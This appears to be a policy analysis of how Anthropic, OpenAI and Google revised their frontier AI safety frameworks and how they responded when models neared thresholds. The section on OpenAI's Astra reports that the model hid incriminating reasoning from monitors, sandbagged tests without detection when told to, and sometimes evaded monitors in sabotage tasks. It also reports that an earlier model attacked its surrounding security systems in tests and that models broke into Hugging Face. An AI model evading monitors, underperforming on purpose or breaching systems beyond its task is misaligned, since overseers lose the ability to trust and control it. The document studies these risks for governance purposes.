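| Anthropic | New thresholds for AI research (2024), state weapons programmes (2025) and misaligned systems (2026) | Self-replication and basic security (2024); the next safety level and insiders (2025); AI research (February and July 2026) | AI research (April 2026) | — |
| OpenAI | Cyberattacks, High and Critical | Biological weapons, High and Critical; AI research, Critical | Size of severe harm; 2021 baseline | Persuasion; nuclear weapons; self-replication; Low and Medium levels |
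| Google | Deceptive models; manipulation; lower levels; stronger security | — | Glossary | Autonomy; misalignment |

Two of Anthropic's changes are hard to classify as stricter or looser. In March 2025 it split its AI-research threshold in two, which could be a clarification but also allows lighter safeguards at the lower stage. In version 3.3 it revised its threshold for new weapons to "better track the threat model of concern", which could fit a change in either direction.

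Anthropic has loosened its promises more than it has tightened them, while Google has no entry under "looser". But Google's change log gives details only for version 3.1, so an earlier loosening would be harder to spot. Google also made fewer precise promises that it could loosen. Anthropic could withdraw a deadline for defining its next safety level only because it had set one. Companies that made vague promises will therefore tend to look better in a tally of loosened promises.

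### What OpenAI changed in one revision

The tighter wording for cyberattacks mattered about sixteen months later, in September 2026, when OpenAI rated the Astra model Critical and described it in terms that closely match the 2025 wording. Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI could have argued that Astra wasn't Critical because it couldn't break into every piece of software. Astra might still have qualified under another criterion in both editions, which covers a model that plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.

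For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. In 2023, a model was rated Critical if it could help "anyone" create a known weapon. OpenAI dropped this condition from the Critical level in 2025, so such a model would now be rated High unless it met another Critical condition. OpenAI must add safeguards before releasing a High model but can continue developing it.

The 2023 High level also included helping an expert develop a new biological or chemical threat, even a weak one, because OpenAI saw this as an early sign of catastrophic new threats. The 2025 edition, published sixteen months later, covers new threats only at the Critical level, and only if they are "highly dangerous". A model that helped an expert make a weak new threat could therefore fall below both High and Critical, and OpenAI would lose that early warning.

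For AI research, the 2023 edition gave the example of a model that, without help, finds and confirms a way to halve the computing power needed for a given result. The 2025 Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed, so a single discovery like the one in the 2023 example is no longer enough.

OpenAI also stopped tracking a model's ability to copy itself and survive without its developer. In 2023, this ability was one way a model could be rated Critical. In 2025, OpenAI made it a research topic because the company considered its account of how the harm would happen too immature. OpenAI's listed response for that topic is to track it as a danger again.

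The 2025 edition dropped persuasion as a category, listing it neither as a tracked danger nor as a research topic. In 2023, a model reached High if it was as persuasive as someone able to change opinion across a whole country, and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Deception is now part of a research topic on undermining safeguards, and tricking people into giving access is part of one on long-range autonomy, but nothing in either list covers mass political persuasion.

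OpenAI probably dropped persuasion in part because it requires a tracked harm to happen at once or be impossible to remedy, whereas propaganda usually works slowly and people can answer it. In its governance framework a year later, OpenAI made the related argument that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand. That document lists harmful manipulation, including interference in elections, as a risk but sets no levels for it. OpenAI has therefore gone from four defined levels of persuasion to none, and then to a named risk without levels. Google added a critical level for manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, which suggests that a threshold can be written, although Google calls its own exploratory.

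The 2025 edition also dropped the Low and Medium levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, argues that the two levels helped people think about how capable different models were. It concedes that they might seem to do nothing, since every decent model was going to be at least Medium and everyone accepted the release of Medium models. Outsiders probably lose the most from the change, because they could have watched a danger rise from Low to Medium before it required any safeguards.

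### Anthropic's promise about the next level

Anthropic calls its sets of protections AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It originally promised to define the tests for each level before it needed them, so that the ASL-4 tests would be defined by the time it developed a model that required ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic dropped this promise in version 2.1, in March 2025. It explained that dangerous abilities don't naturally arrive in groups, so defining a complete next level each time would add needless complexity. Instead, it promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

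The explanation is reasonable, because a model might become dangerous in biology long before it could automate research, and one number can't describe both. The same version also added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, so Anthropic still defined some dangers before it needed to. But it dropped the deadline. Without one, a company can write its next test after seeing how its newest model performs, which a pre-commitment is supposed to prevent.

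### The insider exclusion

Version 2.2 followed 44 days later. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote on its policy page.

Anthropic argued that the biological danger at this level came from many people using a model without safeguards. It considered a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets around the safeguards on almost any request, more likely to cause this than theft of the weights. It added that few employees were capable of such a theft. The argument is weaker than it looks, because one employee who stole the weights and posted them online could also give many people a model without safeguards.

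Google later moved the other way. In April 2026, it raised the security it recommends for its three misuse dangers from "Security Level 2" to "2+", partly to protect against insiders. Examples of such protections include dedicated insider-risk teams and background checks for staff with sensitive access. The change shows that a competitor considered insiders worth defending against at a comparable stage. It doesn't make Google's standard stricter overall, because the two companies' standards differ in other ways.

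### One threshold, five wordings

Anthropic has revised its AI-research threshold more often than any other. It added the threshold in October 2024 and changed it in March 2025, February 2026, April 2026 and July 2026, which makes five wordings in 21 months.

From March 2025, the lower of Anthropic's two AI-research thresholds covered a model that could fully automate entry-level research work. The February 2026 rewrite has no equivalent. A model now meets the AI-research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation. A model that could do all of a junior researcher's work but not a senior researcher's could have crossed the old threshold without crossing the new one. Anthropic notes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds with lighter requirements.

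In April, Anthropic explained that by doubling the rate of progress it meant doubling the speed at which AI itself improves, not doubling the productivity of researchers, as some readers had thought. Doubling the speed of improvement is harder, because twice as much research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress. On its website, Anthropic presented this as a clarification that didn't significantly change the policy. In the policy's changelog, it also played down the revision but mentioned "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

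The July revision covers a case in which AI greatly speeds up research while something else slows it down. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the normal ninefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example to threefold, but AI keeps it at ninefold. A ninefold gain is two successive threefold gains, so AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would otherwise have been. But progress is no faster than normal, so the threshold isn't met.

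Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace may simply continue. The drawback is that if the shortage ends, the yearly gain could jump towards 81, and the company would have had no formal warning while AI was already doing much of the work.

### Google's additions

Most of the visible changes to Google's framework add dangers or requirements. The first edition covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* shows that the second added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) said the third edition covers more dangers, and Digital Watch's *Google DeepMind updates AI safety framework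 for advanced risks* lists manipulation and misalignment among them.

Google's version 3.1 no longer treats autonomy as a separate danger and combines misalignment with AI research. It also adds a lower, "tracked" level, like the one for weapons, that applies when Google "cannot rule out" that a model could significantly undermine human control because it understands its situation and can get around basic oversight.

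In the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI staff member welcomes the lower levels because they start a response before a danger becomes severe. But he or she calls the definition about human control "notably vague" and objects that Google doesn't explain which tests would show that a model had reached that level. The words "cannot rule out" make the threshold easier to reach, since poor tests would leave the danger possible, but a company satisfied with those tests could still rule it out too soon.

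Google published version 3.1 after 207 days, its shortest interval between versions so far. It was still the newest version on 23 September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

### Learning or retreat

The companies present their revisions as the result of learning. When Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, it said it had learned "a great deal" about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. OpenAI points out that it first published its framework well before any model approached the levels Astra reached. Thresholds written before such models existed would probably need some revision.

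Critics can read the same record as evidence that a company lowers its standards when keeping them is about to require a sacrifice. Anthropic's version 3.0 also dropped its commitment to pause, which makes the suspicion easier to understand.

Published comparisons don't settle the question. GovAI's review of version 3.0 and the commentary on Google each cover one revision, while Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks as they stood at one time. Knowing whether each change came before or after a model neared the threshold would help in judging motive. A company may benefit much more from loosening a threshold just before or after a model reaches it than from loosening it years before any model comes close.

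| Change | Direction | Nearest event | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic drops its promise about the next level | Looser | Release of Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, 22 May 2025 | 52 days before |
| Anthropic adds a threshold for state weapons programmes | Tighter | Same release | 52 days before |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders | Looser | Same release | 8 days before |
| Anthropic replaces its AI-research thresholds | Looser | Report that the old threshold was hard to rule out, 10 February 2026 | 14 days after |
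| Anthropic adds a threshold for misaligned systems | Tighter | Same report | 14 days after |
| OpenAI rewords Critical for cyberattacks | Tighter | Finding that Astra may be Critical, 7 August 2026 | 479 days before |
| OpenAI announces its rewrite | Not yet known | Same finding | 11 days after |

Google's change log doesn't link any revision to a model, so the test is of little use for Google. Other deadlines probably mattered too. Google published version 2.0 a week before the Paris summit (Semafor, *Google releases new AI safety framework*, 2025), and the Seoul signatories had promised to publish frameworks by the summit. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet legal requirements.

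The insider exclusion is the best evidence for retreat. Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3, so the edit narrowed what the company had to achieve just over a week before the standard applied. The biological argument for the exclusion didn't depend on anything about the new model, and Anthropic could have made the change in version 2.1. The timing could also have an innocent explanation, since people read footnotes most closely when they have to comply with them.

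The AI-research threshold is more ambiguous. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with one that was much harder to reach. Anthropic had learned that its test relied on subjective judgement, which explains why it changed the test. But that doesn't explain why it also raised the level of ability required, since it could have kept the same level and looked for a better way to measure it.

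Crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own aims. Some of that work continued because Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and version 3.0 requires regular risk reports. The public therefore lost less information from the loosening than the change of threshold alone would suggest.

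Anthropic's first revision is a useful comparison because it came before any of its models needed ASL-3. In October 2024, the company reviewed its first year under the policy and found four shortfalls:

1. It had completed one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months.
2. Tests in one area weren't designed to show the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy. Version 2.0 dropped the margin.
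3. It had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy, which could be read as requiring a formal revision. Version 2.0 removed the ambiguity.
4. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic began tracking these gaps.

Anthropic had reasons for the first two changes. Teams on a three-month schedule had spent their time running tests instead of improving them, and nobody could say with confidence how large a safety margin should be. Anthropic also admitted that it had chosen its self-replication threshold partly to have some limit in place while it learned more about the danger. These changes seem to reflect learning, but in the first two cases the company also responded to missing a requirement by relaxing it, even though no dangerous model was waiting for release. This suggests that a company can relax a rule without commercial pressure, because rules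 can be inconvenient for ordinary reasons.

OpenAI's cyber threshold is the clearest case of an early change that later constrained the company. OpenAI made Critical easier to reach well over a year before Astra reached it, and then paused work on the model. This is some evidence that OpenAI didn't write every threshold for its own convenience. The looser biological thresholds in the same revision are harder to judge. OpenAI wrote at the time that even its most advanced models couldn't yet pose severe risks, but that it was "on the cusp" of models that could.

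OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the planned revision as an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* calls it a rewrite and, like The Next Web, dates most of the current framework to 2023. The basic design does date from then, but the threshold that Astra met dates from 2025. OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the current framework two weeks after announcing the revision. Outsiders could check whether the new version is tighter or looser on cyberattacks by applying both texts to Astra and seeing whether it would still be Critical under the new one.

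## What companies did when a threshold was reached

OpenAI's reworded cyber threshold had no practical effect for almost sixteen months because the company rated none of its models above High. In August 2026, Astra came close enough to Critical that OpenAI had to work out what its rule required.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity level "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. The framework then requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

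Under that sentence, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified a standard, which is easier than meeting one. Elsewhere the framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk while development continues. OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical models, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in 2025, so it still had to write the standard that would end the halt. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership makes the final decision after a recommendation from an internal Safety Advisory Group.

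### Four weeks in August

On **7 August**, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It said it was pausing internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. A White House official told reporters that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

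On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were a significant number of Astra workloads, although some training and evaluation met the new requirements and continued. OpenAI also said it would change the framework.

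**28 August.** OpenAI restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra.

On 1 September, OpenAI rated the model Astra Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI assembled 20 newer ones. While attacking them, Astra found and used two more that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release.

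On 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. It had published a plan two days earlier to give the advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers at first, and later to other people doing defensive work through an access programme called Daybreak Blue.

### Which event caused which pause

The Hugging Face breach had happened less than four weeks before the Astra finding, and news reports tended to run the two together. SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (2026) describes one initiative with two causes. OpenAI's own posts allow a partial separation:

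| After the Hugging Face breach | After the Astra finding | Cause unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access, then let workloads resume case by case | Paused Astra activities that did not meet the new security requirements | Held back the largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August |
| Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, including some of Astra's | Monitored all of Astra's tool use, not only training and evaluation | Planned a new framework |
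| Hardened training systems and extended monitoring | Applied the strictest security controls to Astra workloads | |
| | Delayed the release and limited access to cyber functions | |

The two-week pause belongs in the first column because of both its dates and OpenAI's description of it. OpenAI described the pause on 18 August as already finished, so it must have begun by 4 August, at least three days before the company announced its finding about Astra. That same week, OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios.

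The two-week pause made headlines. Fortune called it the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety concerns, and mentioned it alongside the framework's commitment to pause at the Critical threshold. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but two weeks later it wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to harden its infrastructure. The pause is good evidence that a serious breach can make a company pause training, but much weaker evidence that reaching a threshold can.

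The measures in the second column are the better test of the threshold, but the breach makes even those hard to interpret. OpenAI was already rebuilding its research environments when it tested Astra, so it had new controls to apply and a recent reason to apply them. Nobody can say how much it would have paused if Astra had reached the same score without the breach.

### The case that OpenAI kept its rule

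OpenAI began restricting Astra while it was still unsure whether the model had reached the threshold, 25 days before concluding that it had. The framework calls for a halt when a model reaches the threshold, so OpenAI could have waited for the expert tests to finish. It also announced the finding within a day, although it could have kept quiet about an unreleased model.

OpenAI applied the 2025 criteria to Astra as written and didn't change the definition first.

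OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure. It estimated that monitored work needs roughly 20% more computing power. It also expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work by customers, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

The safeguards also improved on the tests OpenAI reported. Before any outside filters were applied, Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test, based on the Hugging Face breach, gave models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

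### The case that OpenAI bent it

The rule is to "halt further development", but OpenAI never stopped all development of Astra. It paused only the work that did not meet its new requirements. Smaller-scale training continued in August, and the largest run restarted four days before OpenAI announced the Critical rating.

OpenAI can argue that the rule required a halt only once it had found the model Critical, on 1 September, and that its safeguards were ready by then. On that reading OpenAI complied, but the rule never required a halt, and everything OpenAI did in August was voluntary. If the doubt on 7 August was enough to trigger the rule, OpenAI should have stopped more than it did, unless it had already specified a Critical standard that day. The popular account, in which the framework required a pause and the company paused, doesn't fit either reading very well.

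OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. The announcement of 1 September says they must robustly prevent malicious use and rapidly contain unauthorised actions by the model, but it sets no passing score. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI would have delayed the release if Astra had refused 85% of the test requests instead of 91.5%.

The internal monitors that read the model's reasoning had also become less reliable. OpenAI relies on them to catch harmful actions that training has failed to prevent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to underperform on tests without being caught, it could do so, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks.

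OpenAI stresses that the model mostly did this under instruction, and that Astra broke fewer security rules than its predecessor in ordinary tests. These findings suggest that the monitors won't be needed often, but they are weaker evidence that the monitors would work if a model chose to evade them. Under the framework, if a High or Critical model can undermine its safeguards, the argument that those safeguards are sufficient must hold up despite that ability. OpenAI's overview describes the weakness openly and says the company is still investigating its implications.

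On balance, the Critical threshold changed what OpenAI did and probably delayed Astra by some weeks. In practice, OpenAI treated "halt" as something closer to "continue under stricter conditions". That may be a sensible policy, but if OpenAI meant that, it could have written it in 2025.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed clause

OpenAI had already faced a dispute over its wording for the level below, High. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long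 series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

The relevant entry in the framework is a table row with separate columns for risks and safeguards. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment, to the High standard, for "large-scale internal deployment" of a High cyber model, with no mention of autonomy. In the risks column, the framework describes models able to get around OpenAI's controls as potentially dangerous "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI interprets the safeguards requirement as also depending on this condition.

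The plain reading of the cyber row favours the complaint. Another part of the framework calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has both long-range autonomy and High or Critical capabilities in any tracked area. If the cyber row also required autonomy, the two provisions would largely overlap. In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had described cyber as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, so at least one careful reader read the row much as the complainants did.

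There is a case for OpenAI's reading, since the risk column presumably explains why the safeguard exists, and a model that can't act for long by itself poses less of that risk. But long-range autonomy is one of the company's research categories, for which it has set no threshold, so this reading makes a duty that looked automatic depend on a judgement. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and a similar presumption would suit safety frameworks. A company that finds an ambiguity could also publish corrected wording before the release that depends on it.

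The complaint also has a weak point, which is that outsiders could not easily see how OpenAI's staff were using the model. Whether OpenAI broke the rule depends on that use, because the clause covers large-scale use inside the company, while public release requires safeguards against misuse. Internal use seemed a minor issue in February but has looked more important since July, when models in an internal test broke into Hugging Face, though a test might not count as a large-scale deployment.

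### Anthropic's precaution in 2025

More than a year before Astra, Anthropic faced the same problem as OpenAI, a model that might have crossed a threshold. Its policy in May 2025 allowed it to deploy a model if the model was far enough from the thresholds for ordinary protections, or if Anthropic had put the stronger ASL-3 protections in place and checked that the model needed nothing beyond them.

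Anthropic could not show that its models were far enough from the threshold for biological weapons. The models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic later called this a "zone of ambiguity". The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the result was still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

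Anthropic therefore activated ASL-3 as a precaution and released Claude Opus 4 under it. The main new protection was a set of classifiers, smaller models that check what users ask and what Claude answers, and block dangerous material. Anthropic says it added them at a reasonable cost.

Here the rule worked as intended. It made Anthropic build a safeguard before launch and put the burden of doubt on the developer. But the company excluded more insiders from the security standard eight days before the release, and a second problem came to light much later. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and raised its past estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic still put that risk no higher than "low".

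The August report covers a period ending about fourteen months after the activation. If the whole gap fell within those months, part of the protection was missing for most of the time it was officially in force. A company can activate a safeguard on time and still fail to check that it stays on.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause

The promise to pause was the most demanding in Anthropic's policy, and the company withdrew it in February 2026 without ever having had to keep it. Its main reason was competition. In Anthropic's view, if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, those others set the pace and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

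Anthropic also argued that its ambiguous test results made a weak public case for industry-wide action, and that the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It expected to need some protections later that no company could provide alone, and cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining its higher levels so that it could meet them easily, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

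That last point deserves some credit, because a company that keeps the word "pause" but makes the conditions for pausing meaningless is harder to catch than one that deletes the word. GovAI similarly judges that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

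Critics object to the change itself. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* says the promises Anthropic abandoned include one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. It asks how far the company broke its word, and how far it had benefited from people who relied on it. Someone choosing a job in 2024, for example, might have picked Anthropic because of its promise to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which defends the change, replies that the policy had specifically warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. But it concedes that readers could easily have thought the promise was binding.

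Both sides have a point about the text, but the evidence for Anthropic's timing is weak. Anthropic gave up the commitment based on a forecast that a careful developer would pause while careless ones raced ahead. It writes in the new policy that "this situation has not yet arisen".

Less than six months later, OpenAI restricted work on its most capable model without waiting for competitors to do the same, a contrast that Axios drew at the time. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, but OpenAI did not invoke this exception in its announcements about Astra. Its decision is some evidence against the view that no company can slow down alone, but the delay lasted weeks and covered only part of the work, whereas Anthropic was worried about a stop with no end date.

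What replaced the pause is a set of promises that depend on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it has a significant lead.
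- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it thinks this situation is likely, and it is the one in which a pause would set the company back most. Any company can pause without a policy, and Anthropic remains free to do so, as it clarified in April 2026 after readers asked.

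### A threshold met in a share prospectus

The threshold behind those promises became relevant in November. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news article, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The report appeared the day before the company's shares began trading. It seems to be based on a paragraph in the registration document Anthropic had filed for the share sale eight days earlier.

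*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of a paragraph in an Anthropic document for investors. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and the general pace of its progress, not on what its current models had shown.

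One day before that filing, Anthropic published the system card, or safety report, for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it said that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card covers a single model, while the filing is about a trend. The policy's test is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic may "observe or expect".

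Letting a company's expectations count toward a threshold is good design. By the time a series of models shows that progress has doubled, the company has already done the research that produced them, so a rule that required proof would always apply too late. But outsiders then have to trust the company's forecast. Zinner notes that the filing does not say which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

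Anthropic may also have crossed this early-warning threshold earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had seen the private version of the company's August report. The public version put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", while METR calculated from the private figures that it was 1.97, according to Zinner. Both statements are true, but the public one doesn't show how close the acceleration was to 2.

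METR adds that most of the relevant researchers in both organisations lean towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. If it had, the announcement came almost four months late. A difference of 0.03 in a quantity this hard to measure can't settle the question. The case shows that experts can be unsure whether a company has reached a threshold even when the threshold is a clear number.

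"Activated" suggests an alarm and a change of course. The policy's text is milder. When the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to:

- run ambitious research projects on security
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including from its own models
- test Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings
- get better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
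- report on all of this, subject to outside review

None of these is a pause, and Anthropic had already started on some of them, including the security projects, which it launched by April. The policy also lists much stricter measures, such as protection against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. But those are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

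It is also unclear whether the promises to delay, and the strictest requirement for outside review, now apply. They depend on a highly capable model, and Anthropic has determined from a trend that the threshold is met, without saying that any existing model meets it. The promise that covers a company in the lead also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so it might be in force if no competitor were close. In the filing, Anthropic says it is still "evaluating the implications" and will publish more. On 2 December its policy page still listed the July version as current, so it had not rewritten the definition after determining that the threshold was met.

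Anthropic's incentives in this case were unusual, because a finding that AI is speeding up a company's research may appeal to investors, whereas a finding that a model could help make weapons is bad for business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as a plan to have AI improve AI and a refusal to slow frontier development unless the whole industry does. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accuses the company of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while presenting self-improving AI to investors as its competitive advantage. Anthropic's admission may be sincere, but since the result wasn't clearly bad for the company, the admission doesn't show that Anthropic would report an unwelcome result as readily.

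### The cases side by side

| Case | Definition kept? | Measurement kept? | Response kept? | Cost borne |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic activates ASL-3, May 2025 | Yes for the threshold; the security standard had just become narrower | Inconclusive, so Anthropic assumed the worse result | Yes, but with a long gap in the classifiers | "Reasonable", according to Anthropic |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Disputed, because OpenAI read in a condition about autonomy | Yes; it treated the model as High | Disputed | No known delay |
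| Anthropic drops its pause, February 2026 | No; it also replaced the AI-research threshold | Replaced by regular risk reports | No; withdrawn before use | Criticism and some lost trust |
| OpenAI restricts Astra, August 2026 | Yes | Yes; it acted before the tests were complete | In part; some development continued | Weeks of delay and about 20% more computing for monitored work |
| Anthropic meets its AI-research threshold, November 2026 | Yes since July, when it last changed the wording | Partly; METR reviewed the past figures, but the forecasts are not public | Too early to tell; no pause required | None known so far |

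The measurements held up better than the responses. In both cases where a company couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it assumed that the model had, which is more than a sceptic would have expected from voluntary documents. But both companies could also see how to meet the requirements that followed. Anthropic had started building its classifiers before it needed them, and OpenAI was already hardening its systems because of the breach. The only commitment that could have stopped a company indefinitely has been removed.

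No company in the table abandoned a model. The longest delay that can be dated from public statements is Astra's, with 27 days between the first warning and the release. OpenAI had not announced a release date before then, so the real delay may have been shorter or longer. The table also leaves out any model that crossed a threshold without its developer noticing because the tests were too weak.

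## What makes a commitment hard to abandon

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before having to keep it, and OpenAI treated "halt" as permission to continue under stricter conditions. Both companies may have been sincere when they wrote their promises. Making a promise can be the best choice at the time but keeping it can be a bad choice later, even if nothing surprising happens in between. Economists call this time inconsistency.

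### Why sincere promises fail

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the classic account. In one of its examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain. If people were sure that the government would never build dams there, they would stay away. But everyone can foresee that once houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be worth the cost. So people build the houses, and the government then builds the dams. The government makes the best choice available at each moment and still gets the outcome it wanted to avoid.

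In the simplest version, a government sets one policy now, π₁, and another later, π₂. People make decisions x₁ and x₂, and x₁ depends partly on what they expect π₂ to be. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people respond, and S is the value of the whole outcome. A government that could fix π₂ in advance would choose it so that

[∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂] + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0

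The first bracket is the effect of the later policy on the later period. The rest is the policy's effect on what people do beforehand because they expect it. A government that waits until the second period to choose the policy sets only the first bracket to zero, since nobody can change x₁ any more. Kydland and Prescott stress that such a government isn't stupid, evil or short-sighted.

A company also gets much of the benefit of a promise to pause before it has to keep it. Researchers take jobs at the company because of the promise, and lawmakers may hold back from regulating. By the time the company reaches its threshold, it has already had these benefits, and only the drawbacks of pausing remain.

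The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up their freedom to choose, provided others can see they have done so. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its threat to fight becomes believable. Schelling later wrote about a cocaine clinic in Denver where patients could leave a letter confessing their addiction, to a licensing board, for example. The clinic tested them at random and mailed the letter if a test was positive. Patients couldn't redefine a relapse, and they didn't run the tests or decide whether to mail the letter. AI companies have mostly kept the power to redefine what breaks their own promises, test for it and decide what happens next.

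### A promise in numbers

Suppose a developer promises to stop work on a model if it reaches a dangerous threshold. The table gives invented payoffs to the developer in millions of dollars, after subtracting the accident costs it expects to bear itself.

| Situation at the threshold | Stop | Continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rival is close | 800 | 700 |
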